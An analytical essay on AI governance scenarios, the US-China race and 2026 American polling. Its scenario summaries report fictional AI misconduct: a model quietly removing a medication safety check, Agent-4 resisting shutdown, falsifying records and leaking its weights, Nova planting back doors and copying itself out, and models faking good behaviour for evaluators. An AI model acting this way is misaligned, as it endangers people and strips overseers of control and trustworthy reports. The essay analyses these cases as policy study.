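Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation might work if AI developed slowly. But he expects an intelligence explosion in which the situation changes every week, the data are ambiguous and a wrong decision could be fatal. He compares managing it to fighting a war, and thinks safety standards that take years to get through a bureaucracy would be useless. He doesn't trust the companies to manage it either. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, he writes that no lab has shown much willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and that competition could push all of them to race.

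Aschenbrenner also wants a "sane chain of command". He argues that a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he would rather rely on courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders than on a chief executive. Patel replied that a president with superintelligence could be just as dangerous. Aschenbrenner answered that American checks and balances had lasted over 200 years, while the AI companies' governance had failed its first test.

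Aschenbrenner makes a strong case against slow rule-making, but regulation can also mean limits set in advance, and he wants some of these himself. He suggests requiring that a model's reasoning stay legible to humans, and he would drop such constraints only if absolutely necessary. Under The Project, the people deciding whether it was necessary would also be responsible for beating China. A law could give that decision to someone else, though it would need an enforcer who could keep up.

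### China and the value of a lead

*IIId. The Free World Must Prevail* makes the argument for racing. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of a year or two would be as decisive as America's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He fears that a dictator with such power could rule permanently.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner thought China's best models were at most comparable to those of second-tier American companies, but that China could catch up. It could already make chips good enough for AI, at perhaps two or three times the cost for the same performance. It had built about as much electricity capacity in a decade as America had in total, so it might build larger data centres. It could also steal America's algorithms. Without theft, he expected America's better algorithms to be worth as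 much as a data centre 10 or even 100 times larger, so his forecast of a close race depends heavily on theft.

Aschenbrenner considers an early treaty fanciful. He told Patel that cutting nuclear arsenals from 60,000 weapons to 10,000 was stable because a country that cheated would gain little. But if both sides paused just before superintelligence, a country that cheated for three months might win everything. Patel pointed out that huge data centres are visible from space and easy to bomb, which should make cheating harder. Aschenbrenner replied that this vulnerability also gives the losing side a reason to strike first.

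So Aschenbrenner wants America to get well ahead, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. In the meantime, America could use part of its lead for safety, by delaying for six months or by moving computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research. If China carried on during a six-month pause, a two-year lead would shrink to 18 months, but a two-month lead would leave America four months behind. In the second case, Aschenbrenner thinks America would almost certainly race instead of pausing.

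An example in Situational Awareness shows how easily its plan could fail. The people running The Project see ambiguous warning signs about the next generation of superintelligence and consider delaying training by three months. Then they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Situational Awareness doesn't say what they should do, but its reasoning about short leads implies that they would continue training, because the theft has eliminated the time they meant to spend on safety.

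The dates in Aschenbrenner's forecast make this more likely. In June 2024, his security chapter in *Situational Awareness* warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026. He expects the Project to start in late 2026 at the earliest, partly because Chinese spies are discovered. By then America could still protect its newest weights, but it would have lost much of its advantage in algorithms. Aschenbrenner sees this danger and wants the government to act sooner. Others share his concern. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, and warns that a national project would be hard to secure.

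Even a large lead helps only if the country that holds it is willing to slow down. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he would like America's position to resemble its wartime lead over the German bomb project, which was years behind. But the American project continued after investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else stayed. America was still fighting Japan, so this isn't a clean test, but it shows that a project can continue after the race that justified it has ended.

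### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner says the government will take charge of superintelligence whether people like it or not, and he calls this a descriptive claim. He predicts that it will act late and clumsily, but recommends that it start early, tighten security at once, bring in democratic allies and have the Senate confirm the project's leaders. He told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about whether a government project would be good.

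Situational Awareness both predicts and recommends a government AGI project, which it calls The Project. The prediction and the advice are hard to separate because much of Aschenbrenner's evidence for the prediction is an argument that The Project is necessary. Governments often fail to do necessary things, and he complains that AI companies are failing to take necessary security measures. His prediction therefore also assumes that officials will see the need and agree on this solution. Someone could also accept the prediction and reject the advice, or think, as some critics do, that the essay promotes what it predicts.

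### Control without safety

Aschenbrenner isn't confident that The Project would be competent, but he thinks government control offers the best chance of making hard safety decisions well. *AI 2027* gives reasons to doubt this. In its slowdown ending, the president helps run a merged national project with safer models but still chooses to race.

Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the government in AI 2027 acted too late, after China had stolen Agent-2 and nearly caught up. But the president could still have chosen the compromise that would have allowed more time for safety.

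## Do other scenarios and tabletop exercises end the same way?

Some other scenarios end differently, with a treaty that switches off most of the world's AI chips, an international licensing system, or a ten-year delay to superintelligence. But in these stories public alarm rarely produces lasting limits by itself. Something else usually has to happen first, such as a technical breakthrough, a threat of nuclear war or the election of an unusually wise president.

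Three works allow a close comparison. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in early 2026, changes a few assumptions of *AI 2027* and follows the consequences. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, contains the group's finished scenarios, five of them with two endings each. *AI 2040: Plan A*, also from the AI Futures Project and published in July 2026, is a policy proposal told as a story. The table covers the five links of the crisis-then-race pattern.

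| Scenario | What goes wrong | Who takes fright | What governments do | Where the rival stands | What happens to AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete for Control | AI causes four hospital deaths; a leaked memo says Agent-4 may be misaligned | Public, Congress, president | Testing law and research money; shutdown of Agent-4; forced merger | China moves ahead in November 2027 | Race resumes, then a treaty halts it |
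| CFG: Diplomacy | An AI agent copies itself and steals money | Public and most governments | Limits on releasing models, but not on building them | China close enough to worry the president | Continues; ends in licensing or renewed rivalry |
| CFG: Arms race | Each country fears the other's AI | Officials first, protesters later | Secret national project | China level in mid-2027, then behind | Continues until war or a nuclear standoff |
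| CFG: Take-off | Researchers suspect that models are faking good behaviour | A few employees and one rival company | Nothing | Chinese company close behind | Continues |
| CFG: Plateau, second ending | Criminals use an open model for mass hacking | Public | Ban on publishing powerful models | Few officials expect AI to decide a war | Continues behind closed doors |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Repeated scares | Voters, candidates, Washington | Verified deal with China | About six months behind | Superintelligence comes in 2040 instead of 2030 |

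### Four deaths and a short-lived shutdown

*Compete for Control* follows the same timeline as AI 2027. It gives OpenBrain two close American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. Alignment is also slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, two smaller changes that help the humans. China's DeepCent begins more than six months behind and narrows the gap by stealing Agent-2.

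The first alarm comes in May or June 2027. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update software used in dispensing medicines. Neuro-2 removes a rarely needed safety check to make the software faster. Some weeks later, the machines give extra doses, and four intensive-care patients die. The company's researchers find that Neuro-2 had identified the danger but had not reported it. People are already angry about unemployment and suicides they blame on AI, and protests break out in several states.

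Officials respond quickly. The White House places more federal staff in the AI companies. Congress passes a long-debated bill that requires the companies to hand over their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for national security tests and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. This Congress does much more about AI safety than the one in AI 2027, but the law only lets the government examine models and doesn't restrict what the companies build.

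Over the summer, the companies give up most of their caution because of competition. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9% and retrains its model. It can't tell whether the retraining worked or taught the model to hide its misalignment better, but it starts using the model internally anyway because OpenBrain is pulling ahead. OpenBrain uses 3% of its computing power for safety. Elaris has kept its models' reasoning in readable text, which makes them easier to check, but this slows its research so much that it switches to a form of reasoning humans can't read. It still uses NeuroMorph's safety research to look for problems.

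China has almost nothing to do with these decisions. The companies fear each other, and a law could have slowed all three at once without giving any of them an advantage. *AI 2027* obscures this possibility because OpenBrain has no serious American rival, so China is the only competitor its characters can use as an excuse for not slowing down.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4, as in the original story. The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to examine each other under government supervision. Agent-4 has tampered with its records, and human experts find the results ambiguous, but they judge that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned. The White House hears the familiar argument that a shutdown could lose the race to China. It decides that neither country would win if the AI is misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to turn Agent-4 off. For the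 first time, American officials seriously consider a joint pause with China, and they start funding the technology to verify one.

The president has an advantage over the committee in AI 2027, because America can give up its best model and still have another. Elara-3 is weaker than Agent-4, but nobody has found equally serious evidence against it. Having several American companies in this story makes each of them more reckless, but it also makes any one model easier to abandon.

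The restraint lasts only a week or two. Agent-4 had foreseen that it might be shut down and had let Chinese hackers steal its weights, and DeepCent's AI learned a great deal from the stolen copy. American intelligence doesn't know this and sees only that China has overtaken America for the first time, so AI becomes the president's top priority. He uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, where more than 300,000 automated researchers start improving Elara-3. A new Oversight Committee makes the decisions that matter to national security.

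This is the clearest case, outside the two main texts, of officials acting on public alarm and then using it to advance the race. The public's fear does achieve something, since the merged company devotes 20% of its computing power to alignment and control, far more than any of the three companies did before. But China's progress triggers the merger.

The year ends with a treaty, and voters have little to do with it. Agent-4 has published its own weights online and offered help to dozens of governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen countries start using it. In December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The Americans have just regained a narrow lead and are tempted to carry on, but Elara-3 persuades them to make a deal.

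The three leading AI systems then negotiate the terms. They secretly divide up the universe beyond Earth, and a quarter goes to Elara-3 and the humans it serves. The public treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months. After a year, a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

The main author writes in an endnote that the deal could also have collapsed into a world war, that it is hard to tell which outcome is more likely, and that the peaceful one was easier to model. The author also tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and was surprised to arrive at something so close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The author wonders whether this reflects a fact about the world or a lack of imagination. The resemblance isn't strong evidence either way, because two *AI 2027* authors helped choose the events, and the AI that enforces the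 treaty comes from that scenario.

### CFG's version of a warning shot

CFG's *Diplomacy* scenario gives public alarm its best chance of leading to something other than a race. In September 2027 the leading American company, FrontierAI, releases an agent called Nova after government testers approve it. Months earlier, while helping engineers improve the company's security, Nova had hidden back doors in FrontierAI's systems. When a user keeps pressing it to make fast profits from cryptocurrency, Nova uses a back door, copies itself to rented servers in several countries and starts running scams.

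It makes about $140,000 before FrontierAI and the American military's cyber command shut it down. The harm is trivial compared with almost any corporate scandal, but it is easy to understand, and people ask what a smarter AI might do. Earlier research in the story had shown a model nearly escaping from its developer, but policymakers had paid little attention. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that the results were too hard for non-specialists to grasp. If so, a small, vivid crime could affect politics more than a technical report about a much greater danger.

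The president asks American companies to stop releasing new models. Countries hold a summit in Washington, pay for more safety research and plan an international monitoring agency. In mid-2028, work on more powerful AI resumes in both America and China. The companies have better security and spend more on alignment, but no government has limited what they can build.

The first limits come in 2029, after a second alarm. EthosAI, the most cautious American company, announces that it cannot make its newest model safe to release. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to bypass its safeguards, but a single success might let terrorists build a biological weapon. The company asks America and China to ban models above a certain level, including those that companies use only internally.

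The president's advisers split. Those who remember Nova best think AI is now the greatest threat to the country, and the rest still think China is. The two presidents speak over a hotline that their governments set up after Nova's escape, and agree that companies may not release more capable models to the public, but neither country will stop developing them. Both leaders privately know that the agreement does not restrict military AI.

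The story divides here over whether FrontierAI learns to detect deception in a model, not over politics. In one ending, it does. Researchers solve the problem of scheming AI within another six months, and after a year of international debate, America, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in late 2031. Companies need a licence to build advanced AI, inspectors visit their sites, and the treaty's members vote each year on how capable models may become. Licensed companies also pay a 25% tax, which the members share.

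In the other ending, alignment research stalls. Models stop reasoning in readable text, and the ban on releases prevents outside researchers from studying the systems they are trying to make safe. In 2031 FrontierAI's chief executive tells a new American president that wider use of AI would bring growth and keep America ahead. The president approves a one-year trial in secure government data centres, and China does the same within days. The generals treat the trials as a sprint, although officials call them confidence-building measures.

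The same scare happens in both endings, so it can't explain why only one of them leads to a treaty. Even in the good ending, governments sign about four years after Nova's escape, by which time researchers have solved the hardest technical problem and a treaty requires much less sacrifice. If AI progressed as fast as in *AI 2027*, superintelligence would have arrived long before then.

### When the alarm doesn't reach anyone who matters

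The other CFG scenarios break the chain in different places. In *Take-off*, a small team at FrontierAI becomes uneasy because its models behave too perfectly, as though they have learned to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Executives dismiss the worry, and those who persist run into security clearance problems or get bad performance reviews. EthosAI asks the government to slow development and is ignored. A whistleblower goes public and is smeared. When FrontierAI then releases what it calls AGI, people are enthralled. A race can therefore continue without any public backlash. *AI 2027* also has a whistleblower, but in that scenario people believe the whistleblower.

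*Arms race* doesn't depend on a rogue AI either. After FrontierAI shows the National Security Council a model that can find unknown software flaws, the president fears that China will overtake America and starts a secret project with the three leading companies, much as Aschenbrenner expects. News of the American and Chinese projects gets out, and protesters in several countries demand to know more, with little effect. In July 2028 China's president offers a joint pause on military AI and links it to his plans for Taiwan. America refuses because it has no reliable way to check that China would comply.

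One ending is a war over Taiwan. In the other, China blockades the island and threatens to use nuclear weapons, and America agrees to pause some of its military AI programmes if China does too. Outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories in both countries. The government that had refused to sign an unverifiable agreement signs one a few weeks later, once the alternative is nuclear war. The checks are still poor, and each side suspects the other of hiding data centres. This suggests that when a government says it can't verify a deal, it sometimes doesn't want the deal enough.

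Public anger does produce lasting rules in the second ending of *Plateau*. An American company publishes the weights of a powerful model, and in December 2027 a research collective removes its safeguards. Criminals use the altered model to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. People protest in major capitals, and America, China and the EU hastily ban the publication of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By then few American or Chinese officials think AI will decide a war, so nobody objects that the ban would help a rival.

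*Plateau*, *Diplomacy* and *Big AI* all lead to a ban on publishing powerful models. In *Big AI*, faked videos of the American president help to bring the ban about. *Diplomacy* adds a ban on releasing more capable models to customers. These rules reduce misuse, and the largest American companies can tolerate them or even profit from them, since free models compete with theirs. But the rules don't stop companies from building superintelligence in private, though a frightened public could easily mistake them for a slowdown.

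The different endings of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenarios are limited evidence about whether public alarm works, because CFG built the answer into the assumptions it lists at the start of each scenario. *Diplomacy* assumes that a crisis sparks international cooperation and that public concern drives governments to act. *Take-off* assumes that governments and companies will not accept any delay that might give a rival six months. The scenarios are more useful for showing what would follow from each set of assumptions. They also aren't fully independent of *AI 2027*, since CFG gathered informal feedback from that project.

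### The plan for a slowdown

Of these scenarios, *AI 2040: Plan A* is the one where alarm slows AI down the most, and the only one not presented as a forecast. The AI Futures Project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030 if America and China hadn't intervened. Kokotajlo gave four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026): gain time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep the arrangement reversible.

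The deal depends on controlling chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, all in America, China or places that depend on one of the two. Inspectors would send every new chip to a registered data centre. They would find existing chips through sales records and by locating large data centres, which are hard to hide. This would account for an estimated 98.5% of the chips already in use. America and China would then send auditors to each other's sites.

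Companies would keep customers' queries to their AI private but would have to publish everything about how they train new models. This would make cheating hard and let outside scientists look for safety problems. In the early 2030s both countries would raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as good as the best human experts, keep it in secure data centres, and use it to work on alignment.

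The deal could become more dangerous the longer it lasted, because the number of chips in the world would keep growing and the countries would race faster if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times more computing power might make AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times more would make it about ten times faster. At that speed, a race that would have taken a year at the start of the deal could be over in about five weeks.

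His remedy is to make sure each side can destroy the new data centres if the deal fails, which would leave both countries with roughly as many chips as they had at the start. The plan also has an end date because deals weaken over time. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia, expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran broke down much sooner. The authors calculate that a secret project using the other 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

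Checking compliance would be cheap by the industry's standards. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and the checks would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. So the main doubt about Plan A is political.

### Where would the political will come from?

In Plan A, a series of frightening AI developments convinces Washington that it is losing control. Analysts keep warning that China will take the lead if America slows down alone. The characters in AI 2027 respond to the same warning by deciding to race. The president in Plan A accepts the warning but concludes that America needs a deal that binds China too.

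The 2028 election comes before the deal. By then, Kokotajlo told Lawfare, the largest companies in the world could be AI companies, and they might be spending more on data centres than America spends on its armed forces. AI dominates the campaign, and the candidates argue over five plans:

- **Plan D**, the default, is to race at full speed.
- **Plan C** is to slow down by a few months for safety, while staying ahead of China.
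- **Plan B** is to slow down somewhat more and hold China back too, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes.
- **Plan A** is a verified slowdown agreed with China.
- **Plan S** is to shut AI development down.

The story doesn't reveal who wins the election, and assumes that the winner carries out Plan A. Frightened voters make AI the main election issue, but their fear could build support for any of the five plans. A candidate who promised to beat China could answer the same fears with Plan B. In AI 2027, the candidates do something similar by promising both safety and victory.

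*Introducing Plan A* admits that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. It puts much more effort into explaining why China would agree. China's leaders share many of America's worries about AI, and they are also losing the race, so a verified tie would suit them. This is quite persuasive about China, but it makes America's agreement harder to explain, because a tie should put off the country that is ahead.

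Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a plan hasn't passed a stress test if it simply assumes the political change it depends on. The US and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who may inspect military sites, and who sets the limits. Two scenarios for 2028 by the AI company Anthropic show how large this disagreement could be. Anthropic treats a world in which China catches up or moves ahead as a disaster that allows dictatorships to set the rules for AI. Plan A deliberately lets other countries catch up, because its authors are even more afraid of one country having a monopoly.

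A more sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, largely endorses the advice and predicts that fairly competent governments would do something close to it. Both reviewers could be right, since they mainly disagree about how competent the American government will be.

A reader who commented on the announcement raised a different problem, arguing that politicians think of AI and China as unrelated subjects. To want Plan A, they would first have to accept that superintelligence is possible and that the two countries are racing towards it. The reader added that if voters hate AI companies, the simplest promise would be to take the companies over, which needs no agreement with China. Plan A relies on alarm, and government control is the normal response to alarm in the two main texts, so it seems a serious omission not to explain why politicians would prefer a complicated treaty.

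The first half of the story has some outside support. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* predicts that AI will be the most important issue of the 2028 election because its effects will become personal to voters. The second half has less support so far. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna were the only potential candidates who had backed a pause on building data centres as of August 2026. One Democratic pollster worried that Vice President Vance might propose one first. Even if candidates did start to compete over a pause, it would be a domestic measure, and Plan A could still be a long way off.

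In *Plan A*, Congress passes only minor reforms, such as a transparency law in 2027, before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might have been wrong to put the reforms and the deal in this order, because Americans want regulation for reasons unrelated to China and a country that already regulates its own companies is more likely to get a deal. Rodriguez and Cox report another reason, that Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too.

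This revision changes the argument about the race more than the treaty does. If China's progress depends on America's, America loses less by slowing down first than the characters in *AI 2027* believe. America also wouldn't need a president who can persuade voters and Beijing at the same time. But the revised plan would have to survive the period when only America has limits, which is when the limits in *Compete for Control* fail.

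The authors don't expect Plan A to be adopted. They put the chance of it or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of catastrophe. Together these figures give a roughly 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Axios reported that the authors think it is good to recommend what would help, even to an audience that probably won't listen. They hope that a government in a crisis will use whatever plan is ready.

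Kokotajlo cites the wartime alliance between America and the Soviet Union as an example of how fast governments can change. The two countries were hostile until 1941, then coordinated constantly for the rest of the war, even as Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in the same way. The example shows that enemies can cooperate without trusting each other. But Germany had invaded the Soviet Union and declared war on America, and no scare in Plan A makes AI as obvious an enemy.

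### What happens when people play it out

A scenario's author decides what every character does, while nobody controls the whole plot of a tabletop exercise. The characters' moves in *AI 2027* seem natural partly because its team ran exercises of its own. But the team used those exercises to write the story, so they aren't an independent test of it.

*Intelligence Rising* is a separate game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. Races often made the simulated world less stable. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but found them hard to maintain. Unexpected crises could suddenly change a game's direction.

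These results fit *Diplomacy* better than *AI 2027*. People often cooperate when they are free to, but struggle to make it last. However, the paper describes patterns that the organisers noticed, so it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often frightened players slow down.

The think tank RAND has run narrower exercises. In one, players act as senior American security officials during a large cyberattack, and their preferred response depends heavily on whether they blame a foreign country or an AI acting by itself. The scenarios mostly skip the step of deciding who is to blame. In *AI 2027*, everyone knows whose AI the memo is about. After a real incident, officials might spend the first days arguing over whether China was responsible. If they decided it was, the alarm would intensify the race before anyone had discussed misalignment.

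Games played by AI specialists are weak evidence about what real governments would do, and the bias could go either way. Someone who has studied misalignment for years is likely to take an ambiguous warning more seriously than a president would, which makes a slowdown more likely in the game than in reality. But specialists have also read the same scenarios, so if the organisers tell them that China is two months behind, they will recognise the plot and may follow it. Players also don't have to win an election, answer to shareholders, explain a recession or live with the consequences of a war they start.

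Tabletop exercises are also short, so a group can agree on a pause in an afternoon and never find out whether it would have held for a year. In *Compete for Control* the president's restraint fails within weeks, and in *Diplomacy* a new president abandons the agreement two years after it was signed. Organisers could test for this by bringing the same players back a month later, telling them that China has moved ahead, and asking whether they still want to pause. Serving officials and members of Congress would make the test better still, because they know what their own institutions would refuse to do.

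## Would the public turn against AI, and would that change policy?

In *AI 2027*, most Americans dislike AI but have almost no effect on the government until a leaked memo frightens them. Surveys from 2026 support the claim that most Americans dislike AI. The November 2026 elections make their lack of influence harder to believe, since voters turned against data centres in dozens of places and Texans replaced a governor whose opponent had blamed him for the building boom. But these voters seem to have been angry mainly about electricity, pollution and taxes, and limits on construction don't control what a company does inside the data centres it already has.

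### How unpopular is AI?

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random, and all five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In June, Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. More concerned than excited were 52%, while 9% were more excited than concerned, a gap of 43 points, and 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults in March and found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, a gap of 21 points. In October, 57% of 2,545 adults told Ipsos that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good, a gap of 15 points. Pew's gap is probably the largest because mildly hopeful people can choose the middle answer.

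In early October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found 46% viewing AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. People may have been thinking of the AI they use themselves, since 56% use it every week. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which reports the Ipsos survey, also suggests this, since the same respondents split 50% to 49% in AI's favour when asked about its effect on them personally.

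The best-known approval figure in *AI 2027* is OpenBrain's net rating of −35. The closest figures in Navigator's report are for company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI is at 13% favourable and 22% unfavourable, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic is at 6% and 12%. Their net ratings of −9 and −6 are much milder than OpenBrain's, mainly because 65% of Americans are unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Amodei. Among people who have an opinion, 63% dislike Altman and 67% dislike Amodei, compared with 71% for OpenBrain. If everyone else would feel the same way once they had heard of these people, AI companies' ratings could fall most of the way to OpenBrain's just because the companies became better known.

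Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. *AI 2027* predicted that 4% would name AI in 2027, and in its story the leak raises this to 20%. In autumn 2026, Gallup's *Most Important Problem* results have no separate entry for AI. The nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology", at 1%.

The scenario also has 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026. In reality, the opposition that mattered most that autumn came through local ballots, which, unlike a march, have legal force.

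### Safety or a lead over China?

In both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, the standard answer to a call for restraint is that China would win. Whether the public agrees depends on whether the question mentions what people would have to give up to win. Two surveys asked only how much American leadership matters: RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Three others made people choose between priorities: a Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), a Fox News poll (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*), and a poll by the firm Change Research (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

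| Source | Date and sample | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% answered 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
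| Balara | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Should regulation put protecting the public or promoting innovation first? | 80% the public, 19% innovation |
| Swartz | April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority chose stricter rules |

RAND took its result as "a resounding yes" to the idea that America must win. Pew's 43% suggests much less enthusiasm, but adding the people who answered "somewhat" raises it to 77%, close to the 79% who told Gallup that it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. Most Americans would like their country to lead, but most also say they would accept slower progress to keep safety rules.

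The polls' wording probably makes safety look a little more popular than it is. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which suggests people already have them. Its question also included data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. The Fox question set the public's interests against "innovation" and left out foreign rivals. The Change Research survey mentioned China, and a majority still preferred stricter rules. But most voters the firm asked in March 2025 also wanted to slow China's AI development.

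None of these surveys tests the decision at the centre of *AI 2027*, whether to slow down or continue. In the scenario, the public has just read that America's best AI may be out of control, and China is two months behind. A president who wanted to continue would argue on television that the danger from China was worse. Support for stricter rules in April, when there was no such crisis, is weak evidence about whether the public would agree.

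The public's picture of the race also differs from the one in the scenarios. In a Pew survey, 36% of Americans said China was already more advanced in AI, 12% said America was, and 33% weren't sure. Many voters would therefore be reassured to hear that China was two months behind. If people prefer safety and also believe that America has already lost its lead, warnings about China may persuade fewer of them than officials expect. The two findings come from different surveys, though, so it isn't clear how many people hold both views.

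An international agreement has less support than domestic rules. In the Fox poll, voters split 51% to 49% on whether America should coordinate with other countries or act independently on AI regulation. Six in ten Democrats took one side and six in ten Republicans took the other. The question didn't name China, and a treaty with China would presumably get less support. This is a problem for *AI 2040: Plan A*, which depends on a president who can win an election and then make such a deal.

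### Why an unpopular technology can decide few votes

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others, regardless of which side they take. Someone who thinks AI is bad for society may care more about prices and base their one vote on those. And if both candidates promise to be tough on AI companies, the voter has no reason to choose between them on that issue.

The economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in late October 2026 (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Voters also don't clearly favour one party on AI. In Navigator Research polling, 44% said they trusted neither party on the issue or weren't sure, compared with 20% on immigration and 26% on jobs and the economy.

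In the spring, only 6% of senior congressional staff included AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). By late August, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) reported that opposition to data centres had changed the whole campaign and that President Trump had come to the industry's defence.

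In NBC News's election-day exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres had played a crucial or major part in how they voted for Congress, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The figure in Gallup's table is tiny by comparison, but the two polls asked different questions. NBC named the issue, combined AI with data centres, and let voters call any number of issues a major factor, whereas Gallup asks people to name a problem themselves. Someone whose electricity bill has risen because of a data centre might well tell Gallup that the problem is the cost of living. Gallup's question therefore probably understates how important AI is to voters, and the exit poll probably overstates it.

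A small group can still decide a close election. Suppose 5% of voters choose a candidate because of AI, and four-fifths of them choose the same one. If they would otherwise have split evenly, this moves the margin by three percentage points. That wouldn't change the result in a safe seat, but it could easily matter in a town voting on a single data centre.

### What voters did in November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won all but one. Earlier in the year, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed at least five measures in four states.

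More than half of the measures were in Ohio. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to its city charter. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

Opponents tend to get measures onto the ballot where they are already strong, so 40 wins out of 41 overstates national opposition. But opposition is also high nationally. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose one in their community. Earlier, after the 2025 elections, Fortune (2025) cited a poll in which 44% of Americans said they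 would welcome a data centre nearby, and noted that no exit poll had yet asked whether the issue affected people's votes.

Stanciuc reports that Democrats who had campaigned against the data-centre boom also won the races for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated the sitting governor, Greg Abbott. She wants to stop new data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Data centres don't explain the whole result, since voters had larger worries and the president's party usually does badly in midterms.

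Abbott's actions before the vote may be better evidence that opinion can change policy. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, he told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres, presumably with the campaign in mind. The stakes for the industry are large. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of America's planned capacity.

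### When does policy follow opinion?

In a 1983 study of American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro found that when opinion shifted substantially and policy also changed, the two moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. In 2012, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with 39 state policies and found that policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, though more often on prominent issues.

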